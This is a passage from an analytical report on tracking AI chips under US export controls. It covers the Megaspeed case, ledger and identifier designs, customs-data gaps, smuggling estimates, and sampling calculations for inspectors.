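A reader of the log might also have noticed how much Company-1 was buying. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the reported recipient of the servers as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Running them all would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This comparison is much better evidence than the size of the orders, since an honest cloud company can also grow quickly. But the log could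 supply only the number of servers, so a reader would have to find Thailand's capacity elsewhere, and Company-1 could have shown the allegedly false leases to anyone who asked about its own space.

(A week after the court unsealed the indictment, a House committee approved a bill to make chipmakers do more against smuggling, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.)

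### Conflicting counts at Megaspeed

It is unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips are missing. The company rents out computing power and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures that Grunewald cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 through November 2025. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's stock in late 2025. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, or 37 per cent of the total.

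Nvidia later gave a different account. It said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

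The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement on 17 November about the US investigation into Megaspeed. The investigation began in 2024, and US officials carried out an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary imported later left the country.

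In late November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. The department was concerned about diversion to China, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026). The listing reflects an assessment of risk, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. As of 1 December, there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

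A perfect log would have helped with part of this dispute. It would list the serial number of every chip Megaspeed had received and of any it had openly resold. Nvidia could publish how many it had matched, so outsiders would not have to interpret the word "substantially". Matching serial numbers would also prevent Nvidia from counting a chip twice if Megaspeed moved it between two visits. But if nobody logged a transfer, the log could not show whether the 50,000 chips Nvidia first failed to find were in another warehouse or in China.

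Megaspeed has announced that it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched every chip to a serial number from the sellers' records would be much stronger evidence than a total. But it would show only where the chips were at the time of the census, so a chip that was abroad in late 2025 and has since returned would pass.

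A log could have given an earlier warning about Megaspeed's purchases. US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Both statements can be true, because server makers also sell Nvidia's chips. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

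If those suppliers had logged their sales, Nvidia or BIS could have seen each sale soon after it happened and asked about it. This works because the sellers record the buyer's real name. Now that the seven companies are on the Entity List, software could automatically check every new entry for their names. A buyer that expected such a check would order through a company with a different name.

### Renting the computing power

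Megaspeed also served Chinese customers without sending them any chips. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A customer sends its programs and data to the servers over a network and gets the results back the same way. It can train an AI model much as it would on its own hardware, though the owner can cut off its access.

Such rentals were generally legal before the 19 November rule. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

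Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 1,000 H100s, all recorded in the log. In October its customer is a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur. In December a company in Beijing takes over the whole contract. Nobody has sold or moved a chip, so there is no transfer to record. The log is intact and complete, and it lists the correct holder and address for every chip. But 1,000 H100s are above the rule's threshold of roughly 760, so the new contract may be a violation if nobody has obtained a licence.

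An inspection would not help either, because the inspector would find all 1,000 chips in the racks, working and with genuine serial numbers. The evidence that distinguishes the hospital group from the company in Beijing is in the operator's contracts, payments and network records.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and call it relatively invasive because the auditor needs access to the provider's business. A provider could also put its rental records in a Merkle log, which would make later changes detectable. But it could still omit a customer or list an intermediary that rents the capacity to someone else.

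Server makers depend on promises here too. Gigabyte said it had told its customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. Its sales records can show who bought a server, but not who logs in to it.

A chip holder's ownership can change in a way that matters to the rules even if its name stays the same. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald, while Kondi describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If a lender takes over a company like this after a missed payment, or an investor buys its shares, the same company still holds the chips at the same address, so the log records no transfer. But the company may now have a Chinese parent, and its next purchase of chips could need a licence that its last one did not.

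## Who writes the entry, and what ties it to a physical chip

In most of these cases, someone made a false report or no report. Cryptography protects an entry once it is in the log, but first someone has to look at a chip, or claim to have looked, and write the entry. Writers on blockchains call this weak point the oracle problem.

### The oracle problem

A blockchain is an append-only ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator controls it. It works well for a currency such as Bitcoin because a bitcoin exists only as entries in the ledger. If the ledger shows that one account paid another, the payment has happened.

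Physical goods exist outside the ledger. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of someone who buys a physical item with cryptocurrency. The ledger shows the payment, but only a sensor or a person outside the network can report whether the item was shipped. The sensor may malfunction, and the person may lie or make a mistake.

Such a sensor or person is called an "oracle". *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) describes two ways an application that relies on an oracle can fail. The oracle may work as intended while its source is wrong, as when a distributor's scanner correctly reads a false label. Or the source may be right and the oracle may change the data, as when a clerk reads a genuine invoice and types in a different buyer. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) calls the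 problem epistemological rather than purely technical. Anyone can upload a false MIT certificate, and even if MIT uploads one itself, being on the blockchain does not make its contents true.

According to Caldarelli, supply chains make this worse because a full history needs an oracle at every movement of the goods, and the company that supplies the data often stands to lose from bad news. Companies can log the hash of a digital file, but they can't hash a physical object such as a cheese or a server, so they attach a code to it and log the code.

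### What a dairy did about false entries

The cheese example comes from Caldarelli's study of a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that had discovered counterfeits of its products. In 2018 the cooperative began a blockchain project with the University of Verona so that customers could check a cheese by scanning a QR code on the package. The cooperative first wanted to make each product's whole journey verifiable, but that proved unrealistic, and it settled for proof of where the cheese came from.

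To guard against false inputs, the dairy logs only products whose origin an outside authority certifies under Italy's DOP label (protected designation of origin). The authority existed long before the project and has no partnership with the dairy. If it helped one producer lie, it would risk losing the trust of all the others. A separate IT consultant checks the data and uploads it. The dairy could still supply data that contradict the certificate, but the false entry would stay public and the dairy could not later deny making it.

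The QR code remains a weak point because a counterfeiter can copy a genuine one onto a fake cheese, which will then scan as authentic. The cheese's short shelf life limits the damage, since a copied code soon shows an expired product. Caldarelli also concedes that the dairy could have achieved much the same result without a blockchain.

A chip log could borrow the idea of an independent certifier, but one would be hard to find. The DOP authority already supervises the dairy's production, while no comparable body watches resellers hand over accelerators. BIS's end-use checks reach only some sites, usually long after the sale. A copied chip number also stays useful for years, as long as the chip itself does.

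### One entry, field by field

Suppose the reseller from the earlier example sells chip 001 to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The entry might read:

```
Chip:        001
Sender:      the reseller
Receiver:    the data-centre company
Time:        12 November 2026
Place:       Johor, Malaysia
Signatures:  the reseller; the data-centre company
```

Each field rests on somebody's word, and different people can check it.

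| Field | Who asserts it | Who could check it | Who gains by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The sender | The receiver, or an inspector with the chip in hand | A sender who delivers a broken or weaker chip and keeps the good one |
| Sender | The sender | The log's operator, from the chip's previous entry | A thief, or a company that wants to hide its part in a sale |
| Receiver | The sender, and the receiver if it signs | Whoever verified the receiver's identity | Both parties, if the real buyer could not get a licence |
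| Time | The two parties | Witnesses, but only for the time of logging | Parties to a sale that became illegal on a certain date |
| Place | The receiver or the carrier | The carrier, customs or an inspector | Anyone who is sending the chip to a restricted country |
| Signatures | The holders of the signing keys | Anyone with the matching public keys | Someone who has stolen or borrowed a key |

The sender is the easiest field to check because the log already lists the chip's last holder. If the last holder is the distributor, the operator can reject an entry that records a sale by anyone else.

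The date of the sale is harder to verify. Suppose the sale took place on 26 November, a week after BIS began to require licences for transfers within Malaysia. The two companies then have a reason to date it 12 November. Witnessed checkpoints show that the entry was added to the log after 26 November, but they would show the same if the sale had taken place on 12 November and an honest clerk had logged it two weeks late. The operator could require companies to log each sale within, say, two days, and ask for the invoice and delivery records when an entry is late.

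The location may be correct when the company records it but out of date by the next morning if a truck has taken the chips to the airport.

The receiver's identity matters most for export controls, and it is also what a dishonest reseller has the most to gain by falsifying. The reseller's entry could name a real university that bought nothing, or a front company that exists only to sign for deliveries. Requiring the receiver to sign the entry too stops the reseller from falsely naming the university, but not from using the front company, which will sign.

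### What a second signature adds

In *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, Dixon, Cui and Guin describe a ledger in which the sender enters a chip's transfer but remains its recorded owner until the receiver enters a confirmation.

With this rule, the reseller cannot invent a sale to a university in Singapore, even if the university never checks the log, because the reseller does not have the university's key. A buyer also cannot claim chips that nobody sold to it. Once both have signed, neither can plausibly deny the deal unless it can show that somebody stole its key. In the Gigabyte case, a signed confirmation from the Malaysian customer would have been better evidence than Gigabyte's own sales records, because Gigabyte could not have produced it alone.

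An unconfirmed transfer is also useful, because a reader can see which reseller and buyer to question. If the buyer has not confirmed a shipment a month after the reseller logged it, the crate may be lost, the buyer may be stalling, or the reseller may have invented the sale. A reader cannot tell from the log which of these happened.

Two signatures show only that two key holders agreed on a text. A warehouse clerk may sign for eight accelerators after only counting boxes. More seriously, the rule depends on the two parties having different interests. They do in an ordinary sale, because the buyer wants what it paid for and the seller wants proof of delivery, but in a diversion both want to hide where the chips went.

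Suppose the reseller and a trading company in Hong Kong agree to hide their deal. They can log nothing, which leaves no entry with a missing signature for anyone to notice. If the reseller needs to explain where its stock went, they can set up a front company in Singapore to sign for the chips with its own valid key. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a study of blockchains in accounting, identifies the difficulty as tying a digital signature to a real-world identity that somebody can hold to account. A government office could check that the front company is on the business register before issuing it a key. That would confirm that the company exists, but not who controls it or whether investigators could later find its directors.

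If the carrier also had to sign, the pair would have to bribe or deceive one more party. But carriers handle closed boxes, and the forwarder who declared servers as "computer components" in Kuala Lumpur might have found a carrier willing to sign for that description.

### What the internet standard promises

The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, is the closest thing to a general standard for such logs. The IETF published it on its standards track in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), a companion document, describes the commands software would use to submit statements and collect receipts. It was still a draft in May.

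Under the standard, registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false, either deliberately or by mistake. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. The log service must verify the issuer's signature before registering a statement, but it need not understand the contents, which the issuer may encrypt. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that statements may not appear in the log in the order issuers made them.

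Operators may add their own checks in a "registration policy", which they must publish in the log. A policy for chips could refuse a transfer from anyone but the recorded holder, or an entry without a serial number. Two-party signing would take more work, because SCITT is designed for statements with a single issuer. The reseller and the buyer would each register a statement about chip 001, and the operator or a reader would have to match them. Different issuers may also register conflicting statements about the same item, and the standard leaves readers to decide whom to believe. A conflict may be the most useful thing in the log for an investigator, but colluding companies will avoid creating one.

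### Three ways to name a chip

So far, "001" has stood for a particular chip. In practice, what ties the number to the chip can be anything from a sticker to a property of the silicon itself.

A printed serial number is the cheapest way to tie a log entry to a chip. An inspector can read it by eye or with a barcode scanner, but anyone with a label printer can copy it. The people in the Super Micro case allegedly moved genuine stickers onto replicas instead of printing copies.

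An electronic chip ID is a number stored inside the chip. As the blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, test equipment at the fab burns the number into tiny fuses while the chip is still part of a wafer. It typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the chip's coordinates on the wafer. An inspector can read it without opening the package by connecting a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. nacicankaya infers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has such numbers for all its processors, but cites no confirmation from the company.

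A blown fuse cannot be restored, so an attacker can spoil the number by blowing more fuses but can't set it to a chosen value without rebuilding the circuit. That means removing the package, working on the bare silicon with a focused ion beam, and repackaging the chip well enough to pass a laboratory examination. Few smugglers would do this for thousands of chips. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) lists the electronic ID as a way to catch "remarked" chips, which carry a false label. The ID would reveal a controlled accelerator labeled as a weaker, uncontrolled model.

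The ID is much easier to imitate than to alter. The chip returns the same ID to anyone who reads it, so someone who has read it once can program a cheap circuit to return it through the same pins. A replica with that circuit would pass if the inspector only read the ID. To detect the replica, the inspector would also have to make the chip do something the cheap circuit could not.

(The number can leak information as well. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) recommends logging a hash of the ID instead of the ID itself. But an ID made of a lot, a wafer and two coordinates has few plausible values, so the log would need to add random data before hashing, as with other predictable entries.)

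A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids a fixed answer. It is a circuit whose outputs depend on slight differences between chips of the same design, which arise because the manufacturing process varies in ways that nobody can predict or control. At the factory, the maker feeds the circuit various inputs and records the outputs. An inspector later repeats some of the inputs and compares the results. Even the fab could not deliberately make a second chip with the same variations, and *Quantifiable Assurance* rates PUFs as very efficient at detecting clones. But with some designs, an attacker who collects enough outputs can train software to predict the rest. The inspector also depends on the factory's list of outputs, so whoever compiles that list is another oracle.

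| Identifier | How an inspector reads it | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye or with a scanner | A label printer, or the original sticker |
| Electronic chip ID | Through the test pins on the board | To alter a real chip, an ion beam and a new package; to imitate one, a circuit that returns the number |
| PUF | By comparing outputs with the factory's list | A model that predicts the outputs, if the design allows one |

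A chip can also hold a secret key and identify itself by signing a fresh challenge, which is the basis of device attestation. All these methods identify the chip, but none records who owns it. An H100's electronic ID also stays the same if the chip is moved from Johor to Shanghai.

### When a server comes apart

Companies often trade servers or whole racks rather than single chips, and the log could record them that way. With eight accelerators per server, logging the 10,000 in the running example by server would take 1,250 entries instead of 10,000.

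Suppose someone takes 500 chips by removing one from each of 500 servers. All 1,250 servers are still in the building with their genuine serial numbers, so an inspector who checks them against the log finds every one. The log's entries are still true, because they describe servers and the servers have not moved. If the log had one entry per chip, an inspector who read the chips' IDs would find 500 missing.

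A better log would record both the chip and the server that contains it. One entry would state that chip 001 is installed in a certain server, so that a later sale of the server also covers its chips, and anyone who removed a chip would have to log the removal. The industry has begun to record such links for assembly. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes a chain of digital certificates that links each wafer to its chips, each chip to its package and each package to its board. The article also mentions a forthcoming standard, SEMI T26, that covers how parts are combined and who is responsible. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes a digital token for each chip that records the chip's owner and its stage in the supply chain.

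Assembly takes place in factories that have their own reasons to keep good records, but disassembly may take place in a repair shop or a rented warehouse. Often a technician is replacing a failed chip, but if the technician forgets to log the replacement, it looks just like a theft. A dishonest owner could also log a working chip as "failed and scrapped" and then sell it. The log's operator could demand the dead chip back before accepting such an entry.

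Maarten Bron of Keysight, a maker of test equipment, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the security data from a retired processor could in theory make another chip pass for it. The log should therefore mark the identities of scrapped chips as retired, so that any that reappear raise an alarm.

### Signed hand-offs on the chip's own package

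In 2019 Yuqiao Zhang and Ujjwal Guin of Auburn University published a scheme that combines several of these ideas to detect recycled chips, which dealers strip from old equipment and sell as new. *Robust Solutions for Enabling Trust in Digital Circuits* (Zhang, 2022) attributes almost 80 per cent of reported counterfeit incidents to recycled chips.

The manufacturer attaches a small radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag to the chip's package. The tag draws its power from the device that reads it. The manufacturer also measures the frequency of a test circuit in the chip and stores the value. At each hand-off, the company holding the chip adds a signature. According to nacicankaya, this signature covers the electronic chip ID as well as the transfer. Distributors can check the earlier signatures with an ordinary RFID reader, without unpacking the chip or powering it up. The company that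 finally builds the chip into a product checks all the signatures and measures the frequency again. Transistors slow down with use, so if the frequency no longer matches the stored value, the chip is not new.

This works against recycling because the final buyer is the victim and wants to run the test. A data centre that knowingly buys diverted H100s has no such motive. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that people who divert chips don't care much about traceability and are happy to use them in a private data centre. Under Zhang and Guin's scheme, the reseller's signature would be the last one on the tag, because the trading company in Hong Kong would not add its own.

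In *A Systematic Security Analysis for Path-based Traceability Systems in RFID-Enabled Supply Chains*, Heikamp, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed this scheme and 16 others. They call a reported route "sound" if the product visited every stop on it, "sorted" if the stops are in the right order, and "complete" if no stop is missing. They found that Zhang and Guin's routes are sound and sorted even if an attacker controls some of the companies' readers. But the routes aren't complete, and long ones may not fit on the tag. The most common tags hold about 512 bits, the size of a single signature of a widely used type.

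None of the 17 systems guarantees a complete route. One of them, DE-Sword, uses incentives to encourage complete records. Each company commits in advance to a list of the products it has handled, and the design assumes that the company cannot tell which products will later turn out to be bad. Heikamp and colleagues doubt this assumption in general, and it clearly fails for smuggling, because a reseller knows which chips it is about to divert.

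The comparison also favors the tags because Heikamp and colleagues assume that a tag never leaves its product. *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* addresses the problem that even a tag with an unclonable ID fails if someone detaches it from the genuine item. Heikamp and colleagues also think completeness is hard to achieve without strong assumptions about the tag, such as a built-in GPS receiver.

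## Finding missing chips by counting and inspecting

Companies can leave a chip out of every record they keep, but the chip still exists, and it came out of a factory that could have counted it. An inspector can therefore look for missing chips by subtraction:

```
chips made = chips held + chips in transit + chips destroyed
             + chips unaccounted for
```

"Held" means that somebody reliable has found the chip with a known owner. In the running example, where the factory leaves 100 of its 10,100 chips out of the log and people later take 500 others from the data centre, the balance is:

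| | Made | Held | In transit | Destroyed | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After delivery | 10,100 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After the removal | 10,100 | 9,500 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| After the removal, with production taken from the log | 10,000 | 9,500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The bottom row shows what BIS would calculate with only the log and a count of the racks. BIS would find the theft but miss the 100 chips that the factory never logged.

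An error in any other term also changes the remainder. All the counts should refer to the same moment, because if the inspector counts the racks on Monday and the warehouse on Friday, a chip that moves on Wednesday may be counted twice or not at all. A dishonest owner's best way to hide missing chips is probably to report them as destroyed, but normal failure rates limit how many can be hidden this way. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 500 reported failures would be suspicious. An owner who sold 20 chips and reported 65 failures might pass the difference off as bad luck, unless the inspector asked to see the dead chips.

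A remainder also does not show where the chips are, which is why Nvidia's first count at Megaspeed settled so little.

### An independent count of production

The number of chips made has to come from outside the log. nacicankaya proposes using the electronic chip IDs that TSMC probably has in its manufacturing records. TSMC would put the IDs into a Merkle tree and publish only the new root each time it added a batch. The IDs and the size of each batch would stay private, though TSMC could later disclose them to inspectors with security clearance.

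The aim is to protect the records from insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. Investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. nacicankaya reasons that people with such access might also be able to edit production records and erase the evidence that a diverted chip existed. Once the root is public, an inspector who sees the records can detect such an edit.

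The proposal costs almost nothing, and it is more useful the earlier TSMC adopts it. If the United States and China later disagree about how many chips exist, each may suspect the other of having pressured TSMC. A root from before the disagreement would be more credible, and neither government would have to rely on the other's count.

A root by itself doesn't show how many IDs it covers, however, so BIS could not fill in the left side of the balance until TSMC disclosed the list. Because chips get their IDs before packaging, the list includes some that later fail during packaging. To count finished accelerators, an inspector would also need the packager's record of failures.

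The list could also be false from the start. nacicankaya considers this "a somewhat contrived threat model", because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, without any outsider or whistle-blower noticing. This argument is fairly good for chips that TSMC has already made, but weaker for future production, since a factory that knows about the scheme can leave chips off the list when it makes them. If the factory in the running example makes 10,100 chips but lists only 10,000 IDs, the balance after delivery shows no missing chips, and the published root only guarantees that the false list isn't changed later.

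A second count, from a company with no part in the omission, could expose it. Suppose each accelerator needs six stacks of memory. The packager has logged 10,000 chips, which need 60,000 stacks, but the memory maker's invoices show that it delivered 60,600. The extra 600 stacks would be enough for 100 more chips. They might also be breakages or spare stock, but the packager can now be asked to account for them. This works only if the memory maker did its own counting, because two figures from the packager's database would agree even if chips were missing from the log.

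### Two customs offices and one border

When goods are traded between two countries, the exporter and the importer each keep an independent record. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares these records for servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

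Smuggling would produce this pattern if the sender lied to customs and the recipient did not. The sender has a reason to lie, because the export may break Malaysian or US law. If the servers that Malaysian officers seized in 2026 had got through as "components", Malaysia's figures for server exports would not have included them. The recipient has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since China does not enforce US export rules and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling such chips inside China is legal.

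Two customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, but some of these can't explain a gap this large. China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and these would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to account for the difference. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's total, but a few weeks' shipments can't account for most of two years' trade.

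Classification is harder to rule out. Tom's Hardware points out that the customs heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from laptops to AI servers, and an honest exporter might enter a partly assembled server as parts. Comparing a wider group of goods would help test this. If Malaysia recorded about $3 billion more in exports of computer parts than China recorded in imports of them, the missing servers would probably be among those exports.

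Third countries could also explain a large part of the gap. Customs offices commonly record an import under the country where the goods were made, but an export under the last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. An analyst could test this by checking Singapore's and Hong Kong's records for Malaysian-made servers sent on to China.

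Even a real omission need not involve restricted chips, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Juniewicz's phrase "consistent with" therefore seems about right. The gap is strong evidence that Malaysia's figures for direct server exports do not cover all the servers that China attributes to Malaysia, and it is a good reason to look at individual shipments. It is weaker evidence of how many AI chips those servers contained.

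Trade data can also show inspectors where to look. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. That could mean a boom in Malaysian data centres, or that Malaysia had become a stop on the way to China. As with a single data centre, whatever entered the country and did not leave should still be there, and inspectors can count it.

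### How many chips smugglers have moved

Since nobody has a worldwide balance, researchers have to estimate how many chips are missing. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. This is consistent with the earlier figure of more than 450,000. Many of these chips are more powerful than an H100, so their estimated combined computing power is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

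Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. For the "diversion" estimate, it collected indictments and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, more than four-fifths of them from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

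The "resale" estimate uses evidence from inside China, where journalists have interviewed dealers and seen contracts. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the "diversion" estimate by simulation, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

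Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made the other.

| Estimate | Years | Chips smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
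| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method for its resale estimate. The detection rate is the most uncertain figure, and as Epoch AI acknowledges, the evidence does not show whether it is closer to 10 or 80 per cent.

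The $3.2 billion trade gap is roughly the value of 12,000 eight-chip servers, or 96,000 chips, at $268,000 per server, the average in the shipments that Kondi traced. Even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would account for only about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The rest would have had to travel by other routes, or in shipments that Chinese customs did not record as servers from Malaysia either.

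Comparing the number of chips made worldwide with the number held could in principle replace the guess about detection, but both totals would have to be accurate. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so errors of a few per cent in each total could hide all of the smuggling or make it appear where there was none.

### Testing in both directions

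Financial auditors face a similar problem when they check a company's stock. They pick entries from the books and look for the goods in the warehouse, to check whether the recorded stock exists. They also pick goods in the warehouse and look for them in the books, to check whether the books leave anything out.

An inspector who starts from the log draws serial numbers from it and asks to see those chips. In the running example, this can reveal that some of the 500 chips people removed are missing, but it can never find any of the 100 unlogged chips, because their serial numbers aren't in the log.

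To find those, an investigator has to start with physical chips and look each one up in the log. The chips might turn up in a customs seizure, a dealer's advertisement, a repair shop or the sale of a bankrupt company's equipment. An inspector at a data centre can also check every chip in a few randomly chosen racks, including chips the owner did not mention. If the log places a chip somewhere else, somebody moved it without logging the move. If the chip has no entry, somebody made it or sold it outside the log.

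The Shanghai servers were traced back to Malaysia in this direction, although the tracing started from their serial numbers in documents. Kondi's study for C4ADS (2026) also started from paperwork. Most of the Chinese institutions it identified as buyers have ties to the government and its defence industry, and would have been very unlikely to record their purchases in an American log.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its early safeguards relied too heavily on routine inspections of the facilities it had been shown, and Avellar and Grunewald note that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

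The chips that investigators find and then check against the log are not a random sample. If investigators find 60 chips and all of them are in the log, they can't conclude that few chips are missing from it, because the chips that a careful smuggler has hidden in a private data centre are the least likely to be found.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026, researchers found evidence of restricted chips in AI models' published weights, the numbers that training produces, without seeing a chip or a document. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, found patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation, which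 includes the H100.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random starting values generated from a number called a seed. The exact arrangement of those values depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the starting values but leaves traces of them, so DePue could search for the combination of seed and hardware that reproduces those traces.

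The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some will match by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result is from random variation. The strongest matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used. For two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative Unemployment Labs identified is specially configured hardware from Nvidia's rival AMD, and the United States restricts that hardware too. DePue excluded it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others.

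This is strong evidence that somebody created the starting values on Blackwell chips. It is reasonable to infer that the same chips then did the training, but the method doesn't prove it. If they did, each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two or three months.

The traces are much weaker evidence of smuggling. DePue says they do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the rules. All four companies could have rented chips in Malaysia, which was generally lawful until 19 November. The traces also identify only the type of chip, so an investigator has no serial number to look up in a log. A company that had Blackwells and wanted to hide them could presumably create the starting values on an older chip, or keep the weights private.

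### How many chips to check

An inspector who starts from the log can calculate how many chips to check. Let m be the share of logged chips that are missing and n the number of random checks. Each check has a chance of 1 − m of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance P that at least one of them finds a missing chip is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − m)^n

and therefore   n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − m)
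```

With 500 of 10,000 chips missing, m is 0.05. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 checks. If only 50 chips are missing, the inspector needs about ten times as many checks.

| Missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 | 90 |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 459 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 598 | 919 |

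The formula allows the inspector to draw the same chip twice. Avoiding repeats slightly reduces the number of checks needed, for example from 598 to 581. If only one chip is missing, the inspector has to check 9,500 of the 10,000 for the same 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss, so sampling is suited to catching large-scale diversion but not the theft of a few chips.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, as long as the missing share stays the same. Fifty-nine checks would work just as well for a million chips with 5 per cent missing. For Megaspeed, where Nvidia at first could not find 37 per cent of the chips, a check of seven random serial numbers would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

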